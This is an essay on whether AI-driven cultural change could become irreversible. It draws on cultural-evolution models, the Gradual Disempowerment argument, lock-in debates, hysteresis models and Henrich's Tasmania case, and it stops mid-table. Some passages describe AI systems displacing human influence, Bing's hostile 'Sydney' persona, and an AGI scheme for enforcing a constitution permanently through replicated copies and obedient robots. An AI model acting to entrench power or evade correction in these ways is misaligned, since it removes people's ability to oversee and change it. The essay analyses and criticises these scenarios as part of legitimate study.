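# Could cultural change driven by AI become irreversible?

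## The claim that AI could change culture permanently

Culture consists of the beliefs, values, practices and art that people learn from others. It includes languages, wedding customs, ways of baking bread and convictions about what children owe their parents. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now contribute to culture directly by writing prose and songs, selecting the films and posts that people see, and holding conversations in which people try out opinions. Some researchers argue that the resulting changes could become permanent, so that a society could not reverse them even if it came to regret them.

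There is good reason to doubt that AI could change culture permanently. Cultures have always changed, often because of new technologies, and people have later undone much of that change. During the Renaissance, European artists revived Classical ideals of art about a thousand years after the western Roman Empire fell, though they did not revive the society those ideals came from. Anyone who expects AI's effects to be permanent therefore needs to explain what would prevent a similar recovery.

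### How machines enter cultural evolution

Many researchers treat cultural change as a kind of evolution with three parts: variation, transmission and selection. Suppose a cook making lentil soup runs out of cumin and uses smoked paprika instead. This is variation, and the street now has two versions of the soup, or two cultural variants. Transmission happens when other people learn a version, and it often loses information. A daughter might learn the paprika soup by watching at the stove, while a neighbour copies the recipe onto a card and leaves out a step. Selection happens as guests keep asking for paprika, until twenty years later hardly anyone makes the cumin soup, even though nobody decided to abandon it. Selection does not always favour the better soup, because a version can also spread when it is cheaper or when a popular cook makes it. Chance can also remove a version, for example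 when the only person who makes it moves away.

*Machine culture*, a 2023 paper by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, uses these three parts to describe what AI does to culture. It begins with Europe between 1300 and 1600, which took in gunpowder from China (new variants), gained the printing press (a new means of transmission) and turned back to Classical ideas (a shift in selection). Changes of this size have rapid and major effects when they coincide, and Brinkmann and colleagues think intelligent machines now act on all three parts at once.

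A well-documented example of AI introducing new cultural variants comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. In the second game it played a move that, by its own estimate, a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any record of human games, by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. When researchers used a stronger-than-human program to grade the decisions of professionals, they found very little improvement between 1950 and 2016, then a sudden rise after Lee's defeat. Part of the rise came from players who copied AlphaGo, but players also began to find moves that neither earlier professionals nor the program had made. In Go, however, a bad move loses games no matter who invented it. Songs, manners and moral beliefs have no comparable test, so the improvement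 seen in Go may not carry over to them.

Chatbots play a role in the transmission of culture. They run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous collections of human text and produce new text from them. A model stores what people have written, as a library does, but it can also answer a learner's questions. Brinkmann and colleagues point to projects that use language models to revive languages close to extinction. They also see a danger to small communities. The models handle a language badly when they have been trained on little text in it, so community members who let a chatbot polish their writing may gradually lose what was distinctive in it.

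Machines first affected culture by selecting what people see, through search engines and social media feeds. A recommender system may detect that two customers like the same films and then offer one a book the other enjoyed. It may also suggest whom to follow, and on Twitter (now X) such suggestions most helped the users who were already the most popular. Writers and musicians learn what ranks well and make more of it. People also select among machines when they choose which AI products to use and when they rate a model's answers during its training.

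None of this is a claim that the changes would be permanent. Brinkmann and colleagues call their list of possible effects tentative, and several of the effects could go either way. Machines might draw more people into creative work or crowd them out, and might amplify old biases or reduce them. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) described AI as "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture". For example, the systems that fill a catalogue with new songs can also rank the songs that people hear.

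Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that AI also makes cultural change harder to forecast. Researchers use language models to measure a culture, while companies use the same models to build chatbots and agents that act in it. They think that as the measurements become more precise, predictions of where the culture is going become worse. They draw an analogy, and it is only an analogy, to quantum physics, where measuring a particle's position more precisely leaves its momentum less certain. If they are right about prediction, confident forecasts of either permanent change or recovery deserve suspicion.

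### The argument from human hosts

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take a much darker view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They examine how people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any revolt by machines, because companies, governments and individuals keep finding AI cheaper or more convenient than human beings. The cultural part of their argument starts from the fact that, until now, every cultural variant has needed people to carry it.

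Because of this dependence, useful variants, such as a good recipe or a way of settling quarrels, tended to spread as the communities that held them did well. Harmful variants also spread, by exploiting human weaknesses or through coercion, but the dependence limited their harm. If a practice badly weakened the people who followed it, their community lost ground to its rivals and the practice usually disappeared along with it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as an imperfect guardrail, since plenty of institutions have lasted a long time while making people miserable. People have also deliberately steered culture through schooling, criticism and the promotion of values they approved of.

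Printing presses and cameras changed how people made and passed on culture, but people still had to write the books and want to read them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in all of these roles. One AI system can compose a song, another can recommend it, and in time others may form part of its audience. A cultural variant could then thrive because AI systems find it easy to process and pass on, regardless of its effect on people. The guardrail would weaken as culture depended less on human carriers.

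Their early example is "Sydney", a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. It was volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted their exchanges with it, journalists wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm so far is small. The example supports their argument only in part. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating enough to share, and AI companies now usually adjust their public products to keep it from reappearing.

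Kulveit and colleagues mention patience and affection as reasons people might let AI take over so much. Chatbots can readily imitate both, and most people cannot get an unlimited supply of either from others. AI output is also cheap, and companies can tailor it to each person. Once much of a society's conversation and entertainment runs through AI, people who abstain lose company and understanding, much as a person who refuses to hire a lawyer is at a disadvantage in court. Societies can learn to resist harmful new things, as they did with spam and online radicalisation, but they learn slowly, and AI could produce new ones faster than people can adapt.

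The argument describes two dangers, and either could be real without the other. In the first, AI systems become the audience for culture as well as its authors, and human taste stops mattering. That requires AI systems to take over choosing which culture spreads, which goes well beyond writing songs that people like. In the second, people still choose, but from material that AI systems have refined through vast trial and error to exploit their weaknesses. The second danger is easier to believe because it resembles what recommendation algorithms already do. It also leaves more of the old check on harmful culture in place, because a cultural variant that depends on human followers still spreads less well if it ruins them.

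Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In one, which they call relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes while its influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional art, digital media have spread cultural knowledge further, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet these cultures are marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole might end up in a similar position, with people writing and singing as much as ever, but in niches, while AI systems produce most of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues do not consider this plainly bad in itself, but they worry that people would have much less power to steer what came next.

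The comparison is useful because it shows how simple counts can mislead. The number of living languages, working artists or new songs could rise every year while relative disempowerment advanced. The comparison fits less well on causes. Other people, with armies and laws, pushed Indigenous cultures to the margins, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that can happen without a conqueror, through many small and individually sensible decisions.

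Kulveit and colleagues present absolute disempowerment as the extreme case. Culture might come to change too fast for people to understand or benefit from it. It might also harm them, with networks of AI systems using people as a resource in disputes that people could hardly understand. Ideologies hostile to human beings have always had trouble lasting because they needed human beings to uphold them. If AI systems upheld them instead, they could do far more damage. All of this is conjecture about systems much more autonomous than the chatbot that produced Sydney.

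They write that the whole process could end in an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems". The phrase also appears in the abstract of the conference version, *Position* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They say little about what would prevent a reversal, given how strong the claim is. Their closest answer is that changes in the economy, culture and the state drive changes in one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on swaying politics and public opinion, which brings them more profit. Remedies can also backfire. If citizens ask the state to protect them from harmful AI-driven culture, the state gains power over how they understand the world. A country that holds back on AI may also fall behind those that do not.

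These are reasons to think that the slide would be hard to stop. They are weaker reasons to think that people who had lived through it and wanted their influence back could not regain it. Kulveit and colleagues leave the location of any point of no return as a question for research, and they believe that people can still intervene. They add that people may not recognise some of the harm. Their claim also concerns control over whole systems, which is different from the loss of a particular custom or skill, since a society could keep full control of its affairs and still lose a craft permanently.

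### How much of culture AI handles now

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), or roughly one person in seven worldwide. These users create 1.5 billion images a week, according to a company manager cited in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Both numbers are OpenAI's own, and neither measures how much of a chatbot's output people go on to repeat, believe or imitate.

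The French music streaming service Deezer runs software that detects AI-made tracks. In October, Wendel (2026) reported for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that they make up more than half of all new deliveries on peak days. In early 2025 the number was around 10,000 a day, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*.

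People listen to far less of it. AI tracks account for between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload the tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. If the 85% figure still holds, genuine listening to AI music makes up less than half a percent of all streams. So AI has transformed the supply of new variants in music, but listeners have so far selected few of them. Deezer contributes to this result by keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations.

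AI-generated tracks may spread further on other streaming services. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In an eight-country poll that Deezer published with this figure, 74% of streaming users believed they had none. The two percentages describe different groups, and the first counts anyone with even a single such track, but many listeners apparently do not know that their playlists include AI-generated music.

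Wide use does not make a change permanent, and people have given up popular things before. A street that lost its cumin soup could have it again if somebody had kept the recipe, somebody could still cook it and enough of the neighbours wanted to eat it. If every shop had stopped stocking cumin, the neighbours would also need to order it together. The same four questions apply to a larger cultural change brought about by AI: whether a record of the old way would survive, whether anyone could still practise it, whether people would want it back, and whether those who did could act together.

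## What makes a cultural change irreversible

Whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it, as the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. In one sense every act is irreversible. In his example, a couple who spend July in Greece cannot have that July back, even if they stay at home the next year. Similarly, if the street gets its cumin soup back, its residents still cannot get back the twenty years of dinners they ate without it. So anyone who claims that a cultural change is permanent has to name the feature that people might want to restore, whether a recipe, a language or a belief, and say how close a copy must be to count as restoring it.

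### For whom, by when and at what cost

Many changes that people call irreversible can be reversed at a high cost. A government can replant a cleared forest, for example, so Sunstein suggests thinking of a continuum of costs, with literal impossibility at the far end. Whether a change is reversible also depends on the resources of whoever wants to reverse it. A wealthy state that had lost its stonemasons could revive the craft by paying a few hundred apprentices for ten years, but a village might have no way to do so.

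Whether a change is irreversible also depends on the time scale. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, calls a changed state irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. Environmental researchers also use the word to mean that something has ended for good, according to a literature review, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*. The IPCC's sense suits culture better because a revival can come too late for the people who would have benefited. The Renaissance revival of Classical art came centuries too late for a sculptor born in the year 600. However, the IPCC counts only natural recovery, and cultural recovery is mostly deliberate, since somebody has to reopen the school or learn the old song. A definition for culture therefore has to include whether people want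 to recover what was lost and can afford to.

A cultural change is irreversible if a specified group does not undo it within a specified time, either because the group lacks the means or because it is unwilling. These two cases are very different, and much of the disagreement about "lock-in" comes from this difference.

### Four obstacles to getting a practice back

Only seven of Sophocles' more than one hundred plays survive complete. There are still actors to perform the others and audiences to watch them, but the texts are lost and can be recovered only if someone happens to find a copy. Early in the twentieth century, scholars recovered a large part of one, *The Trackers*, from papyrus found in Egypt. A playwright or a language model could write convincing substitutes for the plays that are still missing, but nobody could check them against the originals.

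A language with no speakers is easier to revive if recordings of it survive. The recordings preserve its sounds, its stories and much of its grammar, but learners have no fluent speaker to tell them whether a new sentence is correct or might offend someone. Determined communities have brought languages back from records, though they had to guess at some of what they now speak. Whether that counts as a reversal depends on how closely they wanted the revived language to match the original.

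Duelling could easily be revived if people wanted it. The manuals survive, people still fence and shoot, and a legislature could repeal the laws against it. But hardly anyone wants this, and most people regard the end of duelling as progress. The change has lasted because people approve of it, so a lasting change is not necessarily harmful. The fact that a change lasts also does not show how people came to approve of it. From the outside, a society that had rejected a custom for good reasons would look much like one whose tastes AI had gradually altered.

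In the remaining case, people have the record, the skill and the desire, but none of them can switch alone. Suppose all the parents in a school class would prefer that none of the children had smartphones. A child without one misses the messages in which the others arrange to meet, so each family buys one. Thirty families can agree at a single meeting to give the phones up, but thirty million strangers would find it much harder to reach such an agreement.

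The obstacles often overlap. A lone enthusiast for duelling would also lack an opponent, since men accepted challenges largely to protect their reputations. Some obstacles are also more permanent than others. People who want something enough can train practitioners or arrange to switch together, but they cannot recover a text that has left no trace.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Social scientists use two related terms for changes that past events make hard to escape. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "path dependence" for the way past events shape later ones, and "lock-in" for the processes, such as sunk costs and organisational routines, that make an established choice hard to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as the stricter form, in which a past choice effectively rules out the alternatives. For example,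 a fashion for wide trousers that begins by accident and passes within five years can be path-dependent without being locked in.

Writers on the very long-term future give "lock-in" a more technical meaning. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if an observer would have been notably uncertain before then about how it would turn out in the long run, but afterwards would give a non-trivial probability to far fewer outcomes. The paper's most important case is global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values, whereas afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

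Lock-in is different from irreversibility. If a society became nearly certain to return to its old religion, that return would be locked in. A change can also be irreversible for everyone alive without being locked in, because the distant future is still uncertain.

The philosopher William MacAskill calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows, but he finds the term awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that "lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot leave, whereas in some of the cases that worry him most, powerful people shape society to their liking and keep it that way indefinitely, even though they could change it. Defining lock-in as persistence does not help much either, because a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust in which nothing stays the same for long.

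MacAskill therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to happen had history gone differently, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be, even in the very long run. He sees no sharp boundary between this and lock-in, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

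His wording covers changes that people could reverse but would not. It also requires a change to last a very long time. If AI wiped out a regional style of singing for three hundred years, everyone who loved it would die without hearing it again, yet the loss might fall far short of MacAskill's standard. Other writers use different durations. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the risks of lock-in, requires a feature of the world to stay stable for centuries or longer, a threshold the post itself describes as vague. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in most important century*, has in mind rulers or ideologies that stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Evidence that a change would last a century does not support claims about a billion years, but a century-long change would still matter to the people living through it.

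### Institutions enforced by AI

The most extreme proposal about permanence involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any mental work that people can do. MacAskill's Forethought essay imagines a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution for ever. It would proceed in four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
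2. It gives that AGI the power to enforce the constitution, for example by building all military and police robots to obey it and to stop anyone from making disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident destroys them all.
4. It reloads the original copy from time to time to check whether later versions, which have learned and changed, still hold to the original goal.

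MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. If the rulers could secure power for ten years, they might use those years to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return would then come well before anyone had the technology for permanent control.

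Finnveden and colleagues explain how such an institution might keep its values from drifting. Digital error correction can preserve information almost perfectly. Many AI systems with slightly different histories could vote on hard decisions, which would cancel out random changes in any one of them. A very cautious institution could ban the kinds of philosophical enquiry that might lead to new values. They conclude that an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. One of their examples is an institution that makes sure people revere a particular religion.

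The economist Robin Hanson had already criticised the general idea when it appeared in MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argued that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlast any person, but their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but programmers keep altering it and it decays. He added that immortality does not bring control of the world, since many immortal beings could compete with one another. Hanson thought that only "foom", in which one AI rapidly becomes more capable than everyone else, came close to explaining a permanent takeover, and he doubted that it would happen. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, raised a similar objection: several undying institutions with conflicting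 values might keep evolving through competition.

An AI's original copy can be reloaded, whereas a firm cannot bring back its founders, so reloading is a good answer to the comparison with firms. It works less well against mistakes in reasoning. In a comment replying to Finnveden and colleagues, Wei Dai imagined an AI that accepts a persuasive but faulty argument about what its values require. If the original copy has the same weakness in reasoning, it will accept the argument too. Finnveden broadly agreed that this would remain an open problem for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values.

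The scheme also depends on aligning AI, which means reliably giving it the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody yet knew how to do this. They argued only that such institutions are feasible, and allowed that almost nobody might choose to build one they could not later change. MacAskill, however, considers it fairly likely that some people would try, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves.

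An enforced constitution could leave the records, the skills and even people's wishes intact, and prevent reversal by stopping people from acting together. Enforcement would preserve rules more easily than tastes. An AGI could force people to attend a temple, but making them believe would be harder. MacAskill thinks rulers might get around this by designing the minds of future citizens, most of whom he expects would be AI systems. Permanent change of that kind requires powers far beyond those of a chatbot or a music recommender.

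### Why removing the cause may not be enough

A change can also persist with no one enforcing it. Sometimes removing the cause of a change does not restore the earlier state, which scientists call hysteresis. The following toy model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let x be the share of a community that practises a craft, so that x = 0.7 means 70%. The share changes over time according to this equation:

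dx/dt = r·x²(1 − x) − m·x

The left side is how fast the share rises or falls. The first term on the right represents newcomers, drawn from the fraction 1 − x who do not yet practise the craft. The x is squared because a learner needs more than one practitioner nearby, perhaps a teacher and someone to practise with. If the number of practitioners halves, each outsider becomes a quarter as likely to join. The second term represents people who die, move away or give up the craft. r sets how readily people join, and m sets how quickly they leave. AI could raise m by offering practitioners an easier substitute.

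If r = 1 and anyone still practises the craft, gains and losses balance when x(1 − x) = m. If m = 0.21, this happens at 70% and at 30%, because 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The balance at 70% is stable, since after a small drop gains exceed losses and the share climbs back. The balance at 30% is unstable, since the craft grows towards 70% if its share is slightly higher and dies out if it is slightly lower.

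| Rate of leaving (m) | Stable share | Craft dies out if the share is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.21 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.26 | none | any level |

Now suppose that a new AI tool raises m to 0.26. Because x(1 − x) is never greater than 0.25, losses now exceed gains at every share, and the craft declines towards nothing. If the community gives up the tool when only 5% still practise, m returns to 0.21, but the craft keeps declining, even though it once survived at that level of m with 70% practising. To revive it, the community has to bring in enough practitioners from outside to lift the share above 30%. Making the craft easier to keep up than it ever was before would lower that threshold. If m falls to 0.09, any share above 10% is enough.

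The decline is fast at first and then slows. If m measures yearly losses, the craft's share initially falls by 3.5 percentage points a year, but by only half a point a year by the time it reaches 50%. The fall from 70% to 30% takes about 46 years, and restoring the old conditions at any point in that period would bring a full recovery. The danger is that the loss seems to be levelling off while it is still easy to reverse.

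This hysteresis depends on the x² term. If newcomers needed only one practitioner, x would replace x², and the craft would settle at 74% when m rose to 0.26. Even a single teacher could revive it if the old conditions returned. Hysteresis is therefore more plausible for choirs, team crafts and spoken languages than for knitting, which a person can learn from a book.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, uses an equation of the same form to study how AI affects people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In his model, that ability grows when people search and experiment for themselves, and decays when AI gives them answers straight away. People can keep a high level of ability until AI use passes a threshold, after which it collapses. If it collapses far enough, returning AI use to its starting level does not restore it, and recovery requires apprenticeships,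 protected practice or some other way of rebuilding the skill. The damage may stay hidden while people face only familiar tasks. Battu also finds that the effect reverses if AI encourages exploration, for example by asking users for their own diagnosis before it shows an answer. His graphs use illustrative numbers, so they show how a collapse could happen, not that one is under way.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) examines hysteresis in financial markets where traders rely on similar AI systems. It proves that, within one class of models, the market returns to its earlier state when conditions do, unless human skill has decayed in the meantime. The longer the reliance lasts and the faster skill decays, the further conditions must improve before the market recovers. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) finds hysteresis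 without any loss of skill in a different kind of model, where people act once enough of their contacts do.

There is less evidence from real communities. Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, reproduces the rise and fall of membership in Japan's inland fisheries cooperatives between 1963 and 2023. The model includes an Allee effect, an ecological term for when a population struggles to grow because it has fallen below a threshold size. The fit shows that such a threshold is compatible with the data, but an ageing rural population could produce a similar curve without one. Telling the two apart would require seeing whether membership recovered once conditions improved.

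### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that AI will cause an irreversible cultural change can be set out with one premise for each condition of reversal:

1. **Record.** AI-generated material replaces or buries the record of the old way so thoroughly that people can no longer recover it.
2. **Ability.** People stop practising the old way, and too few practitioners remain for it to regrow.
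3. **Desire.** People come to prefer the new way, so that too few want the old one back.
4. **Coordination.** Those who do want it back cannot switch alone and find no way to switch together.

Conclusion: the group in question does not undo the change, within the stated time, at a cost it would or could pay.

A reversal needs all four conditions, but people can use one surviving condition to repair another. Skilled practitioners can replace a lost record by writing down what they know. People with a good record and a strong desire can train new practitioners, as learners of a silent language do. People who want a change badly enough can form clubs, sign pledges or pass laws. A single true premise therefore supports the conclusion only if the damage it describes cannot be repaired in these ways.

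Loss of desire, the third premise, is the hardest to reverse in this way, because people who do not want the old way back have no reason to use its records or train its practitioners. Desire can still return, as it did when Renaissance readers came to admire the ancient world partly through its surviving books. It would be gone for good only if it stayed weak even among people who came across the record.

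The premises must also hold everywhere that matters. If people in one valley still perform a dance, the second premise is false for anyone who can visit and learn it. The premises are also not independent. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a cycle in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and those systems influence institutions. It suggests that this cycle may be harder to escape than one person's fixed values, because each part slows change in the next. Such a cycle would weaken desire and coordination at the same time, leaving fewer people to restore either.

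### Why irreversible mistakes deserve extra caution

Suppose a town is considering whether to close its last lace-making school. It estimates a 60% chance that nobody will miss the school, in which case closing it gains the town £30,000, and a 40% chance that people will come to regret the loss, which would cost the town £40,000. Closing now is worth 0.6 × £30,000 − 0.4 × £40,000 = £2,000 on average, so it looks slightly worthwhile. But if the town could find out which is true by waiting a year at a cost of £5,000, it would close the school only if nobody would miss it. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × £30,000 − £5,000 = £13,000 on average. If the town could reopen the school at no cost, it would have no such reason to wait.

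The economists Arrow and Fisher made this argument about nature in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). As Sunstein recounts, they considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. If the authorities are unsure how valuable the forest is, and logging would destroy it permanently, they should count the loss of future choices as a cost of logging. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying such a commitment "quasi-option value". Fisher later named three requirements: uncertainty about costs and benefits, a prospect of learning more with time, and at least one irreversible option.

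When the change is cultural, the prospect of learning more is doubtful. Foresters can study a redwood forest without coming to care less about trees, but people who wait to see how AI changes their values may judge the result by their new values, and so learn little about whether they should have allowed the change.

An irreversible loss justifies caution only if it is also bad and reasonably large. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but does not call for a special policy. He treats unique things, such as a species of tiger, as a separate matter. People who mourn its extinction do not think of it as a loss that money could repay, and many would feel the same about losing a language. This affects how they should think about the loss, but it does not settle how much they should give up to prevent it.

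Blocking change also does harm, some of it irreversible. Sunstein gives the example of a country that cuts its use of fossil fuels and turns to nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Similarly, if a community with twenty elderly speakers of its language refuses AI tools that could help record and teach it, the chance to use them may be lost when those speakers die. In the lace-making example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the loss from waiting exceeds 16.

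Safeguards against lock-in can also cause it. MacAskill's 2022 book described a "lock-in paradox", in which a society must fix some institutions in place to keep its values from being fixed more completely. It proposed limits on how dominant any one country could become, and a long period of reflection before humanity takes irreversible steps. Hanson replied that an authority strong enough to enforce such limits might itself freeze values, and sooner than open competition would.

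## Skills that disappear when people stop learning them from each other

A craft can decline while plenty of people still practise it, because each generation may learn it slightly less well than the one before. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, everyone who wants to learn a skill, such as making fishing nets, tries to copy the best practitioner. Most end up worse than their teacher because they forget steps or misunderstand what they see. A few end up better, through luck or experiment, and the best of these becomes the teacher of the next generation.

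Whether the skill improves or decays depends on three quantities:

change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

α is the copying loss, meaning how far the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill. β measures how widely learners' results spread, and N is the number of learners. The constant 0.577 comes from the probability distribution that Henrich chose for learners' results, and ln is the natural logarithm.

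Suppose α = 7 and β = 1, in arbitrary units of skill. With 1,000 learners, the best practitioner is about 6.908 (ln 1,000) above the average. Those who copy her end up 6.423 below her on average (7 minus 0.577), so average skill rises by 0.485 each generation. With 500 learners, the copying loss is the same, but the best practitioner is only 6.215 above the average, so average skill falls by 0.208 each generation. Average skill stays level at about 616 learners.

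That number depends heavily on how hard the skill is. If α rises from 7 to 8, the group needs about 1,670 learners to keep its average skill from declining. N includes only people who are learning the skill and can see who is best at it, so a country of sixty million may have a very small N for thatching roofs.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas covered the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. People on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets. At Rocky Cape, an archaeological site in Tasmania, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only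 one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago.

Henrich attributes the loss of skills to the sea, which cut the Tasmanians off from most of the people they might have learned from. He starts with an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants at European contact, leaves out children, and assumes that men and women practised different skills. That leaves 800 to 1,000 people who could learn a given skill from each other. In a group that small, skills that were hard to copy would have decayed, while easier ones could go on improving. Tasmanian stone tools did improve somewhat over the same period.

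If the model is right, a small group might also fail to recover a complex skill even when someone is clever enough to reinvent it. An islander who worked out how to make a good barbed spear would have had too few learners for any of them to match her. The skill would have decayed again within a few generations, perhaps without leaving a trace for archaeologists to find.

Many archaeologists do not accept this account of Tasmania. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After they stopped, Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces, all of which are harder to make. Henrich calls the island's boats crude canoe-rafts,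 while Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy. The most striking loss on Henrich's list, the end of fishing about 3,800 years ago, is also in doubt. He mentions a rival theory that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, and replies that his argument does not depend on fishing.

The critics also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner, since children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had shown that if people copy the best practitioner part of the time and their parents the rest, skill changes more slowly but the break-even number stays the same. But Vaesen and colleagues describe simulations in which the link between population size and skill disappears when people copy only their parents, or whatever most people do. An earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, had raised the possibility that Henrich's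 result was an artefact of his model's strong assumptions.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation for complex toolkits, such as a risky environment, and only two supported population size. But Collard, one of the critics, had worked with Ruttle and others on *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), which compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex tools. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), however, reported a laboratory experiment in which paper planes improved most in the smaller populations.

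So I would not use 616, or any other threshold, as a forecast for a real craft. Henrich's safer claim is that copying loses something every time, and that a skill lasts only if some learners make up the loss.

### How the Polar Inuit got the kayak back

The Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, of north-western Greenland lost several clearly useful skills. By the time European sailors met them in 1818, they no longer had kayaks, bows and arrows, or the spears that other Inuit used for fishing. LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent (2016), in *Living on the Edge*, think a massive epidemic some generations earlier was the likely cause. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* describes a longer decline, in which an isolated and shrinking population stopped building kayaks and other things that required wood. The two accounts are compatible, because boatbuilders who rarely have wood get little practice, and an epidemic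 can then kill the few who remain.

In the 1860s a shaman named Qitdlarssuaq, fleeing vengeance for murder, reached the Polar Inuit after a journey of many years from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada. About 50 people had set out with him, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, which warns that accounts of the migration are inconsistent. *Introducing the North Water* recounts that some 16 reached the Polar Inuit, who then numbered only 100 to 140. One of the migrants, still alive in 1903, told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that they had taught their hosts to build kayaks and hunt from them, shoot reindeer with bows, spear salmon, and build snowhouses with long entrance tunnels. Reindeer and salmon had been plentiful before then, the migrant recalled, but the local people had no means of catching them.

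Qitdlarssuaq decided to leave after about six years, *Living in an oasis* reports, but many of the migrants' descendants stayed. LeMoine and colleagues report that a century later, about 38% of the population could trace some ancestry to the migrants.

A handful of people who could demonstrate the skill were enough for the Polar Inuit to recover it, without a written record. The community was still tiny after the migrants joined, so the recovery doesn't fit Henrich's population thresholds well. It fits the simpler idea of a transmission chain, which had broken among the Polar Inuit but continued among the Baffin Islanders. If the Baffin Islanders had also given up kayaks, the Polar Inuit would have had nobody to learn from. This is why communities that keep old skills alive matter to people far outside them.

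Recovery can also be partial. Henrich describes how people in the Banks Islands, in the Pacific, forgot how to make canoes and had begun to relearn it by the mid-nineteenth century. Their new canoes were cruder than the old ones and could not safely leave the local islands.

### What happens when learners use AI

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) added AI to Henrich's model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They distinguish between using AI as a complement and using it as a substitute. Someone with an essay to write could use AI as a complement, by asking for suggestions and then writing the essay herself, or as a substitute, by asking for the essay and perhaps editing the result.

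Both uses lower α by helping learners avoid mistakes. They also lower β by making results more alike, because a language model tends to produce what is common in its training data. In the main comparison, substitution cuts both quantities by 50%, while complementary use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%. The table applies those cuts to the example of 1,000 learners with α = 7 and β = 1.

| Way of learning | Average learner, compared with the teacher | Best learner, compared with the teacher | Learners needed to break even |
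|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.42 below | 0.49 above | 616 |
| Complement | 5.05 below | 1.51 above | 204 |
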